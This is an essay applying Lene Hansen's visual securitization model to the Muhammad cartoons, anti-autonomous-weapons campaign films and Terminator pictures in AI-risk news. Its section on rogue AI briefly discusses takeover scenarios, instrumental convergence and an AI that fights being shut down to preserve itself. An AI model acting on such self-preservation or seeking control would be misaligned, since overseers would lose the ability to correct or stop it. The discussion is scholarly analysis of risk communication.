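# Visual securitization and Terminator imagery: Lene Hansen's framework applied to killer robots and AI risk

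## What is visual securitization?

In international relations, visual securitization refers to the role of images in turning an issue into a matter of security. Lene Hansen, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, set out a framework for studying it in *Theorizing the Image for Security Studies* (2011). She says it occurs when images present someone or something as threatened and in need of immediate defence, or when political actors argue that images do so. She applied the framework to the crisis over a Danish newspaper's cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad.

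Other researchers have since applied the framework to new subjects, including autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have long used weapons with some autonomous features, but the newer class described in *Tappajarobotit eksistentiaalisena uhkana* (Hanhijärvi, 2022), a Helsinki master's thesis, would choose the target, fire and finish the task with no human in control. Campaigners and journalists call such weapons killer robots.

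### From speech acts to images

Hansen's framework extends the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the core members of the Copenhagen School. They argued that issues become security issues because people make them so, not by nature. An actor, typically someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object, meaning whatever needs protecting, such as a state or a national identity. The actor then demands emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. This is a securitizing move, and it becomes a securitization if the audience accepts it, as the online E-International Relations essay *Analysing but Not Seeing* explains. Desecuritization is the reverse, moving an issue out of emergency terms and back into ordinary politics.

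The original theory dealt mostly with states. In 2009 Buzan and Wæver added macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. One of their examples was the nuclear disarmament movement, in which the securitizing actors were citizens' groups. Their warnings of war between the superpowers helped bring about arms control treaties.

Scholars disagree about whether securitization is bad. Many studies have found that it weakens democratic decision-making and hardens images of the enemy. Rita Floyd argued in 2007 that it can also be positive when it serves the interests of the majority and deals with a problem better than normal politics would. Wæver later conceded that, although desecuritization is preferable in the abstract, particular situations may call for securitization.

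Securitization theory took the idea of the speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that does something instead of describing it, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the 1998 book on this point: "by saying the words, something is done". On this view, declaring a threat to national survival is also a speech act.

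The school's definition does not strictly require words. As Hanhijärvi points out, an act qualifies if it constructs an existential threat, justifies emergency measures and wins over the relevant audience, and a photograph could in principle do all of that. In practice, the three authors looked for rhetoric and grammar, and critics complained that they focused mainly on the speeches of political elites. Michael Williams objected in 2003 that visual media had become central to political communication, so a theory confined to language would miss much of how security politics now takes shape.

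Images were also hard to fit into securitization theory. A securitizing speech can state who threatens whom and what has to be done, but a picture does this poorly. A photograph of an atrocity may seem to demand action, but, as Hansen argued in *How images make world politics* (2014), nobody can deduce from the photograph alone what that action should be. Some researchers who wanted to include images in the theory therefore held that an image can "speak security", meaning that it can construct a threat to a referent object unaided, while others held that an actor must frame it first. The "or" in Hansen's definition covers both possibilities.

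### Hansen's model

The model tells an analyst to study an image together with the words around it. It has four components:

1. The image itself.
2. Its immediate intertext: the caption, headline or article that appears with it.
3. The wider policy discourse: the political debate on the subject that the image touches.
4. The texts that constitute the image: what people say and write about this particular picture, and so what it comes to mean.

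The policy discourse and the constituting texts are easy to confuse. A parliamentary debate on immigration belongs to the policy discourse even if no speaker mentions a drawing. A minister's statement that the drawing insults a religion is a constituting text, because the minister is telling an audience how to see it. Analysts can combine the components differently in each case. Hansen also has them look at how an image draws on earlier images, which is why she calls the model "inter-visual/intertextual" in the abstract of the 2011 article.

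In Hansen's account, three properties set images apart from words: immediacy, circulability and ambiguity. As Hanhijärvi describes them, immediacy is the capacity of images to provoke faster and stronger emotional reactions than text, especially when viewers think the image is authentic or recognise what it shows. Circulability covers the material and social conditions that let images reach very large audiences. Wide circulation can strengthen an image's part in a securitization, but it also exposes the image to people who will read it differently. Ambiguity is the lack of a fixed meaning, a serious matter for securitization because viewers may be unsure who needs protection and what response would protect them.

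Hansen attributes disagreement over images partly to real contests over identity and security, not only to misunderstanding or cultural difference. She distinguishes four strategies of depiction that image-makers commonly use in these contests. An image can show its subject as evil and threatening. It can belittle the subject by making it look weak or strange. It can show something familiar, sacred or superior as the thing to be defended, for instance by depicting ordinary people going about their private lives. Or it can show a group as persecuted or under threat, often alongside a call for "us" to act on its behalf.

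An image's genre, meaning the kind of image it is, determines how viewers relate it to the world. News photographs have authority because people take them to record reality objectively. People expect exaggeration and irony from cartoons. The Terminator pictures in the press come from film stills, which are not presented as a record of anything beyond the film, though they may still frighten viewers.

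### The Muhammad cartoons

On 30 September 2005 the newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* printed 12 cartoons under the heading "The face of Muhammad" and a subtitle citing freedom of expression. The editor Flemming Rose had commissioned them to challenge what he saw as an unreasonable fear of criticising Muslims in Denmark. Over the following months the dispute escalated into violent demonstrations and the burning of embassies. In *Images, Identity and Security*, a conference talk from early in her research, Hansen said that between 50 and 100 people died. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, she later named the crisis as the starting point for her work on images.

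The most notorious drawing, by Kurt Westergaard, shows the Prophet with a lit bomb in his turban. According to Hansen (2019), in *Billeder og den sikkerhedspolitiske dagsorden*, some people saw it as an accusation against Muslims and Islam as a whole, while others saw it as a criticism of those who use religion for extremist ends. Rose has defended a reading close to the second. In an interview on the website of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, he was asked about critics who had likened the cartoons to Nazi propaganda against Jews. He replied that the cartoons target a religious doctrine and not a group, and that Westergaard's in no way demonises Muslims.

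In the theory's terms, which go a step beyond Hansen's wording in the 2019 essay, these readings of the same drawing support two security stories with the roles reversed. In one, violent extremists are the threat, free expression is the referent object, and people defend it by continuing to publish. In the other, the drawing itself is the attack, Muslims and their faith are the referent object, and defending them means getting an apology or a ban or, for a few, violence.

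The other parts of the model help explain why people read the cartoons so differently. Several of the 12 cartoons mocked the Danish refugee debate and *Jyllands-Posten* itself, but they circulated to viewers outside Denmark who did not know the references and had no way of recognising the satire. Genre also mattered, because Danish editors and politicians thought of editorial cartoons as innocent. Hansen describes their shock that anyone could treat them as a security matter.

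In the domestic policy debate, the Danish government and newspapers insisted that they had no quarrel with Danish Muslims, only with a small group of fundamentalists. Yet they also called on Danish Muslims to show that they were democrats. Hansen observes that nobody would have asked this of people from Jutland. The category of the "good Muslim" thus implied a suspicion that those who used it denied having. When the cartoons appeared, people in this debate were already distinguishing between those who belonged and those who had to prove that they did.

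Other Danish media reprinted the Muhammad cartoons soon after their first publication, and no further debate followed. Hansen uses them as an example of how it can take months of argument to persuade an audience that an image is exceptional. This delay is hard to explain if the cartoons' effect came mainly from their immediate emotional force. It fits better with a model in which people have to give an image its meaning. That meaning also kept changing. In 2011, Hansen asked the cartoonist Christoffer Zieler to find a way of showing the cartoons without reproducing them, and he drew a comic strip. By 2019, she writes, reprinting them even in a scholarly work was a political act.

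### Can an image act alone?

Heck and Schlag (2012), in *Securitizing images*, give the image a larger role. They treat it as an "iconic act", an act of showing and seeing that has securitizing power in its own right. They analyse a *TIME* cover from the summer of 2010 that shows a young Afghan woman whose attackers had cut off her nose and ears, with the headline "What happens if we leave Afghanistan". The cover set off a heated American debate about using such images to justify continuing the war.

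Schlag's later methodological chapter, *Imaging security*, develops the theory by drawing on the art historian Horst Bredekamp. He compares showing an image to saying "I do" at a wedding, because the act itself makes something happen that neither the maker's nor the viewer's intentions fully explain. Schlag objects that scholars of discourse often treat images as another expression of narratives they already know from texts, and overlook composition, style and symbols.

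The proposed remedy is iconology, which the art historian Erwin Panofsky developed for Renaissance art. The interpreter first describes the people and objects that anyone with ordinary experience could recognise. The interpreter then uses knowledge of literary and historical sources to identify the conventional or allegorical content, such as recognising a woman with a child as the Virgin Mary. Finally, the interpreter asks what the symbolic form expressed in its historical setting.

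This seems right as a warning about method. Form partly explains why one picture of an event lasts while hundreds of others fade, as Hansen accepts. The "Hooded Man" photograph shows a prisoner at Abu Ghraib in Iraq standing on a box with wires attached to him. Hansen attributes its fame partly to its simple composition and its echoes of the crucifixion and of lynching photographs.

The evidence favours Hansen on the narrower question of whether an image can securitize without words. Heck and Schlag's own example relies on its headline. Without it, the cover shows an atrocity but doesn't indicate what American troops should do, and a reader could just as well conclude that years of war had failed to protect this woman. The Hooded Man needs text to establish even the basic facts. Hansen points out that a viewer cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the person under the hood is a prisoner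 or a guard, or rule out that the scene is a rehearsal for a school play.

People have also used the same picture to support opposite policies. In 1992, photographs of emaciated prisoners in camps in northern Bosnia reminded some observers of the Holocaust, and so of a duty to intervene. Hansen recalls that others took them as proof of ancient Balkan hatreds and a reason to stay out.

Politicians also used the picture of Alan Kurdi, a small boy who drowned in September 2015 as his family tried to reach Greece from Turkey, to support different policies over time. They first connected it with a more open refugee policy, and the United States and Canada promised to take more people. Six months later the European Union and Turkey made a deal that in effect closed the route to the Greek islands. Hansen writes that the Turkish prime minister defended the deal by saying it would stop more children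 like Kurdi from washing up on the beaches.

Hansen does not claim that words always determine an image's meaning. She faults one critic's reading of a magazine cover based on the Hooded Man for relying on the printed words to conclude that the figure is a victim, when viewers might equally see a menacing avenger. Schlag calls iconology "highly compatible" with Hansen's four components, so in practice the two camps differ mostly over how long to study the picture before turning to the text. The deeper disagreement may be impossible to settle by observation, since people rarely see a famous image without accompanying words.

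### International icons

Hansen's 2011 model suits a single crisis and the images at its centre. She later studied images that last beyond their crises. International icons are freestanding images that circulate widely and that people recognise and respond to emotionally. Hansen sorts them by reach. A foreign policy icon is familiar within one country, a regional icon across several, and a global icon more widely still. The boundaries between these categories are loose because circulation is hard to quantify, as Hansen admits, and recognition is even harder.

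When Hansen studies icons, she still examines an image's composition and the text around it, but she also asks what happens to the image afterwards. Artists and activists copy an icon whole or insert parts of it into new pictures, which helps keep it famous. This reuse also means that an analyst should look for effects over a longer period. She finds no direct, immediate effect of the Abu Ghraib photographs on American policy, but critics of the United States were still invoking the hooded prisoner a decade later.

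This later work distinguishes between discrete and generic icons, which is especially useful for analysing pictures of robots. A discrete icon is one particular image, such as the Hooded Man. A generic icon is a scene or set of elements that recurs across pictures until it becomes a visual cliché. Hansen's 2019 essay describes how such motifs come to stand for whole security problems, such as a polar bear on an ice floe for climate change, or an anonymous hacker and running code for cybersecurity. Strong pictures of cybersecurity are hard to find, and autonomous weapons present much the same difficulty, because a photograph of a drone or a gun turret cannot show their defining feature, which is that they select and attack targets without further human intervention.

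## How do campaigns against autonomous weapons picture the threat?

Campaigners have mostly drawn the danger or acted it out, because a photograph cannot show a weapon choosing its own target. Many of their pictures come from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other organisations founded the campaign in October 2012, according to its handbook for activists, the *Campaigner's Kit*. It launched publicly in London in April 2013.

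The campaign sought a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies adopted them. The handbook also states the goal positively, as keeping "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Neither version is easy to illustrate. Earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions could point to widespread harm to civilians, as Hanhijärvi observes, but this one opposed weapons that armies had hardly used.

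Hanhijärvi's 2022 thesis applies Hansen's model to three of the campaign's videos and compares them with the handbook and six speeches that campaigners gave at UN meetings between 2013 and 2020. In these texts, the campaign presents autonomous weapons as a threat to all of humanity and a ban as the way to avert it. Hanhijärvi counts the ban as an emergency measure because it would override states' usual freedom to decide which weapons they acquire. This uses the term loosely, since negotiating treaties is ordinary diplomacy, but Buzan and Wæver made a similar allowance for nuclear disarmament.

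### The three videos

*No Country Would Be Safe From Fully Autonomous Weapons*, dated 5 April 2018, is a film of just over a minute. It opens on an animated city under a red sky, where swarms of drones blow up civilian and military targets. A caption warns that we are about to cross a moral line. Later the drones single out individual civilians and fly straight at the viewer. The flags of South Korea, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and Russia overlap with these scenes. The film ends with the UN emblem and text urging states to act before it is too late and saying they could negotiate a ban by the end of 2019. Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) records that the campaign first showed the film at the April 2018 UN talks on autonomous weapons.

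*Facing Fully Autonomous Weapons*, from 19 October 2018, is also animated, but it shows events through the eyes of someone in a flat. The resident follows news of the attacks, then watches from the window as drones destroy nearby buildings. Finally, the drones turn towards the resident. The accompanying words raise the question of who would be responsible for such an attack: the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot.

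The third film, *Will Fully Autonomous Weapons Spark Wars?*, came out on 21 August 2019 and runs for nearly two and a half minutes. It mixes animation with documentary and news footage of tanks and drones that various states have developed. It also uses acted scenes and clips from an interview with Stanislav Petrov to tell how the Soviet officer refused to act on a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983. The captions credit his decision partly to his respect for human dignity, and add that a weapon would feel nothing and never tire. The film ends with a mushroom cloud rising over a city.

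Hanhijärvi finds three of Hansen's four strategies of depiction in these films. The weapons look evil and threatening. They attack familiar or revered things, including a school bus, churches, the US Capitol and New York with the Statue of Liberty. The films also show people as persecuted by weapons that pick them out by their faces and even aim at small children. The films don't use the fourth strategy, belittlement. A weapon that looks feeble or silly is hard to present as a threat to humanity.

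None of the films shows who launched the weapons. The campaign's texts similarly tend to present the weapons as the active party. The handbook, for example, warns that autonomous weapons "could seduce states into more armed conflicts". Hanhijärvi connects this with Marshall Beier's criticism that the campaign against landmines treated weapons as agents, which makes it harder to discuss who is responsible for using them. The second film raises the question of responsibility in words but shows none of the people who might be responsible.

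The flags are the only visual hint of human responsibility. In Hanhijärvi's reading, the texts treat states as part of the threat mainly once they have opposed regulation, while the videos include states simply for developing the weapons. The captions support this reading because they name China along with the other five states, and the handbook lists China only as an investor in the technology. The choice of flags is less clear. The handbook lists the same five governments as having rejected a treaty, so the flags could equally represent the treaty's opponents.

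### What animation and captions do

Animation is the films' main genre, and Hanhijärvi compares it to the editorial cartoon. Viewers expect a cartoon to make a political point, so the form suits a call to ban something. The violence may provoke strong feelings, but the drawn style makes the weapons look like a distant problem or even science fiction. By contrast, the documentary footage in the third film suggests objectivity, although it shows the machines but no autonomous attack. These are inferences from genre, and Hanhijärvi did not test them on viewers.

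Hanhijärvi argues that the films' strong images help them cross language borders but that their English text holds them back. The thesis probably underrates the films' reach, since the campaign's activity report lists translations of the first film into ten languages, including Arabic, Russian and Japanese, and of the second into three. The audience was still modest, with view counts in the thousands or tens of thousands when Hanhijärvi was writing.

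The thesis's most important finding for Hansen's framework is how much the films depend on their words. Without the captions, a viewer could not be sure whether the drones are autonomous or remotely piloted, since both would look the same. The part the states play would also be unclear. The pictures show civilians and cities in danger, but only the text extends the referent object to soldiers, every country and so humanity as a whole.

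The remedy is the least clear element of the three films. Its only visual sign is the UN emblem in the first film, which becomes a call for a treaty only through the caption. The thesis contradicts itself on how many of the films name a remedy in words. One passage says that only *No Country Would Be Safe* does, while a later one says that the text in both 2018 films calls for a treaty. The campaign's activity report mentions both films but does not resolve the contradiction. Both passages imply that the 2019 film, the longest and most elaborate of the three, raises alarm without naming a remedy.

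In the speeches, moral objections often overshadow the security threat. In 2013, one speaker quoted Robert Latiff, a retired American general who regarded death by algorithm as the ultimate indignity. The videos give moral and security arguments similar weight, probably because a burning city is easier to animate than an affront to human dignity. The Petrov story is the exception, because it illustrates the moral argument through a person exercising the kind of judgement the campaign wants to preserve.

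Hanhijärvi also finds desecuritization in this material. States normally treat weapons development as a national security matter and keep it out of public debate, and the campaign tries to open it to debate again. The 2019 film disputes the claim that autonomous weapons would reduce the risks to troops, citing the speed of fighting and the danger of hacking. The campaign therefore raises the alarm about autonomous weapons while also questioning the secrecy and urgency with which states justify acquiring them.

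### Robots running amok

The machines that Hanhijärvi describes are drones and tanks, not humanoids. The campaign has also tried to distance its language from the films people have in mind. In a statement to states on 14 November 2019, published by Human Rights Watch (2019), it said that its coalition was not driven by concerns over "killer robots running amok" and that the real danger was to "our very humanity".

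This is a fair description of the speeches, but it fits the videos less well. Less than three months earlier, the campaign had released a film that ends with a mushroom cloud over a city. Machines that destroy cities with nobody visibly in command are close to robots running amok, whatever their shape.

The campaign's name makes the distinction harder to maintain. Peter Asaro, one of its spokespeople, began an interview in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) by saying that people tend to picture the Terminator, although the subject is any weapon that picks its own targets. Russell (2022), an AI researcher who supports a ban, calls the term "killer robots" misleading and says the weapons already exist. Three weeks before the campaign's statement to states, the American television programme Inside Edition ran an item headlined *The Campaign to Stop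 Killer Robots Wants to Keep 'Terminator' From Happening* (2019).

### David Wreckham

The campaign does use a humanoid robot, but as a campaigner against the weapons. At the London launch, a talking robot named David Wreckham, apparently a pun on the footballer David Beckham, handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. Article 36's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013) calls Wreckham a "friendly robot campaigner". Campaigners then delivered a letter asking the prime minister for a clear policy on the weapons and support for a ban. In March 2019, the robot appeared at a protest at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, which Reuters, Politico and Deutsche Welle covered.

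Hanhijärvi does not analyse the mascot, but it can be read through Hansen's categories. Wreckham's genre is street theatre, and nobody in the square would have taken the robot for a weapon. Its depiction comes close to the strategy missing from the videos, because it makes the killer robot comical. A comical robot conveys an existential threat poorly, but it helps attract photographers to a disarmament event and shows passers-by that the campaign does not oppose robots as such.

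The joke depends on someone explaining that the campaign's robot mascot is friendly. Without that explanation, a news photograph of a life-size humanoid outside Parliament, beside a headline about killer robots, could easily pass for an illustration of the threat. Fortune (2013) opened *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*, an article about the launch, by remarking that the scene had "all the trappings of a sci-fi film". So although the campaign's videos avoid humanoid robots, the press can still illustrate the threat with pictures of its mascot.

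The campaign has also staged scenes without a robot. In October 2018, campaigners stood outside UN headquarters in New York in white disposable boiler suits and red bandanas. Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018) says the event produced "striking stock photographs", which suggests that the campaign staged it partly to supply pictures.

### Slaughterbots

The best-known film on the subject, *Slaughterbots*, came mainly from outside the campaign. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, made it with Stuart Russell. Cussins (2017) reports in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that Russell presented it in Geneva in November 2017 at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The seven-minute film is set in a world where autonomous weapons have become cheap and common. Its drones, each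 smaller than a saucer, hunt in swarms and use social media data to find people who have shared a particular critical video. The film had more than 2.5 million views when DW described it in *Should 'killer robots' be banned?*, far more than any of the three campaign videos.

Hanhijärvi recommends the film as a future test of Hansen's model but does not carry out the test. In the model's terms, the film's genre is acted fiction until the end, when Russell appears as himself, an expert, and warns that the technology already exists and that the window to act is closing fast. Digital Trends quotes Russell as saying that the film is more than speculation, because it shows the results of combining and militarising existing technologies. Cosmic Log's *AI activists make a movie about killer robots* also describes the film as combining present-day technology with "future-tense nightmares".

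*Slaughterbots* relies heavily on persecution to depict the threat. The victims die for something they shared online, so the referent object includes free expression as well as human life. The weapons in the campaign's animations seem to act for themselves, but the drones in *Slaughterbots* kill the audience of a critical video and so plainly serve somebody's political purpose. The film is further from the Terminator than its title suggests, because the danger is that people get hold of an effective weapon, not that the weapon turns on its makers. It still needs Russell's speech to turn the story into a demand for action.

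A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, followed on 30 November 2021. The website *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots* presents the first film as a warning of what was coming and the second as showing that autonomous weapons have arrived.

### From weapons to data

Stop Killer Robots has since widened its focus to include AI-enabled targeting, systems that support military decisions and, more broadly, "the automation of harm by armed actors", according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Its main objective is still a treaty on autonomous weapons, though its mission statement, which in 2018 referred to a ban, now refers to prohibiting some of these weapons and regulating others. The report describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when someone collects a person's data without consent and can end with an algorithm selecting that person as a target.

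Parts of this approach are older. Jones argued in *Digital Dehumanisation*, a 2021 essay for the campaign, that killer robots would process people rather than see them. The essay's pictures include a software engineer with code projected on her and a man walking past a wall covered in surveillance cameras. The documentary *Immoral Code* is about how upbringing and values shape human decisions (Human Rights Watch, 2022). The campaign screened it in New York in May 2025 for diplomats about to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN. Later that year, the campaign published an interview about Israel's reported use of the decision-support systems Lavender and Habsora in Gaza. More recent items on its website are about AI targeting in Iran and Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm AI".

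The newer pictures are more authentic by Hansen's criteria, because viewers walk past real surveillance cameras every day. But they are also less precise. Projected code is close to the generic icon that Hansen identified for cybersecurity, and nothing about it suggests a weapon. The wider remit also makes the remedy harder to picture, because it now includes data protection and the conduct of investors as well as a treaty. Much of that is ordinary politics, so a photograph of a camera on a wall is a more suitable illustration than a city under a red sky.

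## What does a Terminator picture do in a story about AI risk?

Like the campaigners, news editors illustrating a warning about AI and human extinction have no event to photograph. Many have used images from the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity with an army of machines. An article in the Gulf Times called the films' red-eyed cyborg "a seductive image, particularly for the media".

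### A film prop under an extinction headline

*Robots to Destroy Human Race, Expert Warns*, from the English edition of the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, is a clear example. Hansen's study of the cartoons and Hanhijärvi's thesis do not cover press pictures of this kind, so the reading below is a new application of Hansen's model.

The image is a Reuters photograph of a robot from *Terminator 3*, on display for the film's 2003 premiere in Los Angeles. Anyone who knows the series will see the machine as a killer, but a viewer cannot tell from the photograph who needs protection or what anyone should do. A picture of the series' best-known figure, a metal skeleton with red eyes, has the same limits. On its own, the skeleton fits only one of Hansen's strategies of depiction, the evil and threatening subject.

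The immediate intertext, here the headline and caption, supplies some of what the picture leaves out. The human race is the referent object in the headline, and an expert warns that robots will destroy it. That is most of a securitizing move, but neither the headline nor the caption proposes an emergency measure. The caption also weakens the warning by identifying the photograph as an old one of a film robot at a premiere.

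The picture is a news photograph rather than a film still, with a date, a place and an agency credit, but its subject is fictional. *Killer Robots Need This Killer Feature* (Meyer 2016), a *Fortune* article on limits for autonomous weapons, has a similar photograph, which shows a Terminator robot in the paddock at the 2009 Spanish Grand Prix. Both photographs are authentic, but they are not evidence about AI.

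A Terminator picture has immediacy because viewers who recognise the machine recall the film's whole story. They also remember that they saw that story as entertainment. Popular Science's *Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You* describes knowing jokes about a robot uprising and outright fear-mongering as two ways to get people to look at robot news. A Terminator picture can be used for either, and readers may be unable to tell which the editor intended.

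The third component, the wider policy discourse, now includes a well-known warning about extinction. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement adds urgency to the headline's claim, but it still doesn't specify any measures, and it doesn't mention robots.

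Readers who know the debate on AI risk may take the Terminator as shorthand for any AI that escapes human control, while those who know the debate on autonomous weapons may take it as a forecast of what armies will build. The picture suits the first reading much better than the second.

### The complaints about the picture

The fourth component is what people say about the image. They usually talk about Terminator pictures as a type and rarely about the Los Angeles photograph itself, which makes the metal humanoid what Hansen later called a generic icon. Much of what they say is complaint about these pictures.

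Several of these complaints appear in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous Effective Altruism Forum writer skluug. In a 2018 interview, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a Terminator on every article. In 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that science fiction about robots that hate humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of those stories find the whole subject ridiculous.

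In Hansen's model, complaints about Terminator pictures help constitute the pictures' meaning. A reader who has often heard that AI risk is "not like Terminator" may see such a picture as a sign of careless journalism and trust the article less. The complaints also keep people talking about the film. For example, a Stanford web page announcing the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* carries a Terminator photograph.

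Officials have used the film to reassure people. In The New York Times' *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016), Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, acknowledged the fear of "killer robots and Skynet" but said the Pentagon did not envisage anything like that. He said its weapons would be closer to the comic-book hero Iron Man, with a human always in the loop for life-and-death decisions. Russell told Crowder (2017) about a meeting where a very senior defence official, citing expert advice, similarly ruled out a Skynet-style takeover by autonomous weapons.

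Russell took this answer as a sign of how badly he and his colleagues had failed to communicate, since they were not warning of a takeover. In securitization terms, the official rejected a threat that nobody in the room had raised and did not respond to the one they had. The Terminator picture makes this easier because the danger it shows, though frightening, is one that a defence ministry can sincerely rule out.

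### Weapons that already exist

Russell's own warnings have appeared under a picture of a Terminator. In *The Independent*, *Robots will 'become lethal' and leave us 'absolutely defenceless', leading professor warns* (Griffin, 2015) reported on Russell's article in *Nature* beneath a picture of "perhaps the most famous fictional killer robot". But the text describes armed quadcopters that could search a city for enemy fighters and kill them.

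The headline and caption around the picture make the story more like the film. Russell had written, as a definition, that autonomous weapons "become lethal when those targets include humans". The headline turns this into a prediction that robots will "become lethal", as if they were about to change character. The caption says that killing machines could be a reality in 20 to 30 years, while the article reports Russell's view that all the necessary technology already exists and only needs combining.

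Picture editors were among several groups that put the danger decades away. Russell recalls that Human Rights Watch and 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners were estimating 20 to 30 years at the time, while his robotics colleagues said 18 months at most.

Russell objects that Terminator imagery misleads the public into thinking that autonomous weapons are science fiction, and that it suggests the danger is a network that becomes conscious and hates humans. He explains the autonomy that matters in a weapon with the example of a chess program. Its programmers do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before, but it has no awareness or ill will.

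He helped make *Slaughterbots* partly to give people a different picture, and says that stills from it gradually began to replace Terminators in the media, though he gives no count. At the 2017 UN meeting where the film was first shown, the Russian ambassador still angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. A government that opposes a treaty has reason to say this however the weapons are depicted.

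Scholars of international relations have made similar objections. *Beyond the Terminator* (2022), a conference paper by Ingvild Bode listed in the programme of the British International Studies Association (BISA, 2022), examines Google image results for terms such as "weaponised AI" and identifies three recurring themes. The pictures place killer robots in a distant future, which masks the autonomous features of weapons already in use. The West is their reference point for a global technology. They also make military AI look clean and orderly.

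In *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, Nadibaidze (2024) describes pictures of humanoids holding guns, pressing nuclear buttons or marching in ranks with angry faces. Nadibaidze objects most strongly to the story of an uprising that these pictures evoke, because it makes the danger seem inevitable and leaves out the people who decide to develop and use the technology. Armed forces mostly plan to have humans and machines work together, so the difficult questions are about how the two share decisions, which a picture of a robot acting alone cannot illustrate.

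These pictures also reach specialists. When diplomats and campaigners met in Vienna in April 2024 to discuss regulating autonomous weapons, Nadibaidze photographed a cut-out of a metallic robot at the entrance.

Both scholars interpret selected pictures and do not measure how common they are. Their readings are also not fully independent of each other, since Nadibaidze thanks Bode for comments on a draft. But *The Independent*'s page is a good example of what both criticize. The picture and caption make a near-term weapon look futuristic, and nobody in the picture launches it. The drones in the Stop Killer Robots videos also attack with no commander in sight, so this second problem is not limited to humanoid robots.

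A definition of autonomy, like the Terminator picture, can draw attention away from existing weapons. Ernst and Bächle (2019), in *Autonomous weapons*, discuss a paper that China submitted to the UN talks in April 2018, which defines autonomous weapons as impossible to switch off and able to learn beyond human expectations. No existing weapon fits this definition, and Ernst and Bächle suspect that it is meant to divert attention from weapons that can already act independently. They also find that experts reject comparisons with the Terminator but still spend much of their time on speculative scenarios.

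Some outlets print a picture of a humanoid robot with a caption saying that killer robots do not look like this. The caption corrects the impression of what the weapon looks like but does not explain who would use it or when. The picture still draws attention to the page, and readers who only glance at it may miss the correction.

Realistic photographs can mislead too. Nadibaidze notes that many articles use pictures of the MQ-9 Reaper drone, which is not an autonomous weapon. Many photographs come from the US Department of Defense, whose images are free to use, and they tend to show training or tests rather than combat. Nadibaidze would prefer pictures that include the people behind the systems and the soldiers and civilians they might affect, for example by showing destroyed homes. Her blog uses images where it can from Better Images of AI, a non-profit that commissions artists to make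 free alternatives to the usual robot pictures.

### Is rogue AI like the Terminator?

The Terminator comparison is more apt for the risk of losing control of AI. skluug reduces that concern to two claims, that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The films start from the same premises, and skluug thinks that telling people otherwise only makes them feel stupid for having understood the issue.

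The usual reply is that film robots hate humanity, whereas the real concern is instrumental convergence. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals could all have reasons to protect themselves and gain resources, and so might remove people as obstacles without malice. skluug answers with lines from the films. In the first, Skynet decides on extermination because it sees all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. In both films the motive is self-preservation, which is close to what the researchers describe.

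skluug concedes that the time travel is absurd and that the films barely portray superintelligence, since humans and machines fight on fairly even terms. A machine far cleverer than people would leave them no such chance, so on this point the real risk would be "worse than Terminator".

Another objection is that many researchers expect a different kind of catastrophe. The journalist Dylan Matthews made this case in a Vox article with a headline about something "creepier" than the Terminator. He drew on two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and described the second as machines gaining influence through persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant influence more broadly, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

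skluug's last argument is about candour. People who work on AI risk disown the film because they fear sounding crazy, then describe something that sounds exactly like it, and listeners wonder whether they are being evasive. This is persuasive against a flat denial. It is less persuasive as advice to lead with the comparison, because a listener who hears "like Terminator" may think first of the time-travelling assassin.

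The essay mainly defends the plot, though, whereas newspapers print a picture. The metal skeleton is a soldier of Skynet, a computer network with no face. A viewer has to remember the story to connect the skeleton with the problem of an AI that resists being switched off. Someone who has never watched the films would see only a sinister robot.

The still also omits the human decisions that the film includes. In the lines that skluug quotes from *Terminator 2*, people make two choices before anything goes wrong: they pass the Skynet funding bill, and "human decisions are removed from strategic defense." Bode and Nadibaidze's charge that such pictures hide human choices therefore applies to stories about rogue AI as well, though more to the still than to the film.

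This explains why the same picture misleads more above an article on armed drones than above one on rogue AI. Almost everything a viewer remembers from the film is wrong for drones, which already exist, have no aims of their own, and are sent by a person or government. For rogue AI, the body and the gun are wrong, but the plot raises the right question, which is whether people can stay in control of a system more powerful than they are.

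### How common are these pictures?

*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders et al., 2025) tested whether robots dominate the coverage of AI, as critics often imply. It examined 589 illustrated articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle, published in six German national newspapers and magazines in 2019 or in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Three coders recorded the objects in each of the articles' 818 images.

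| Share of pictured objects | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
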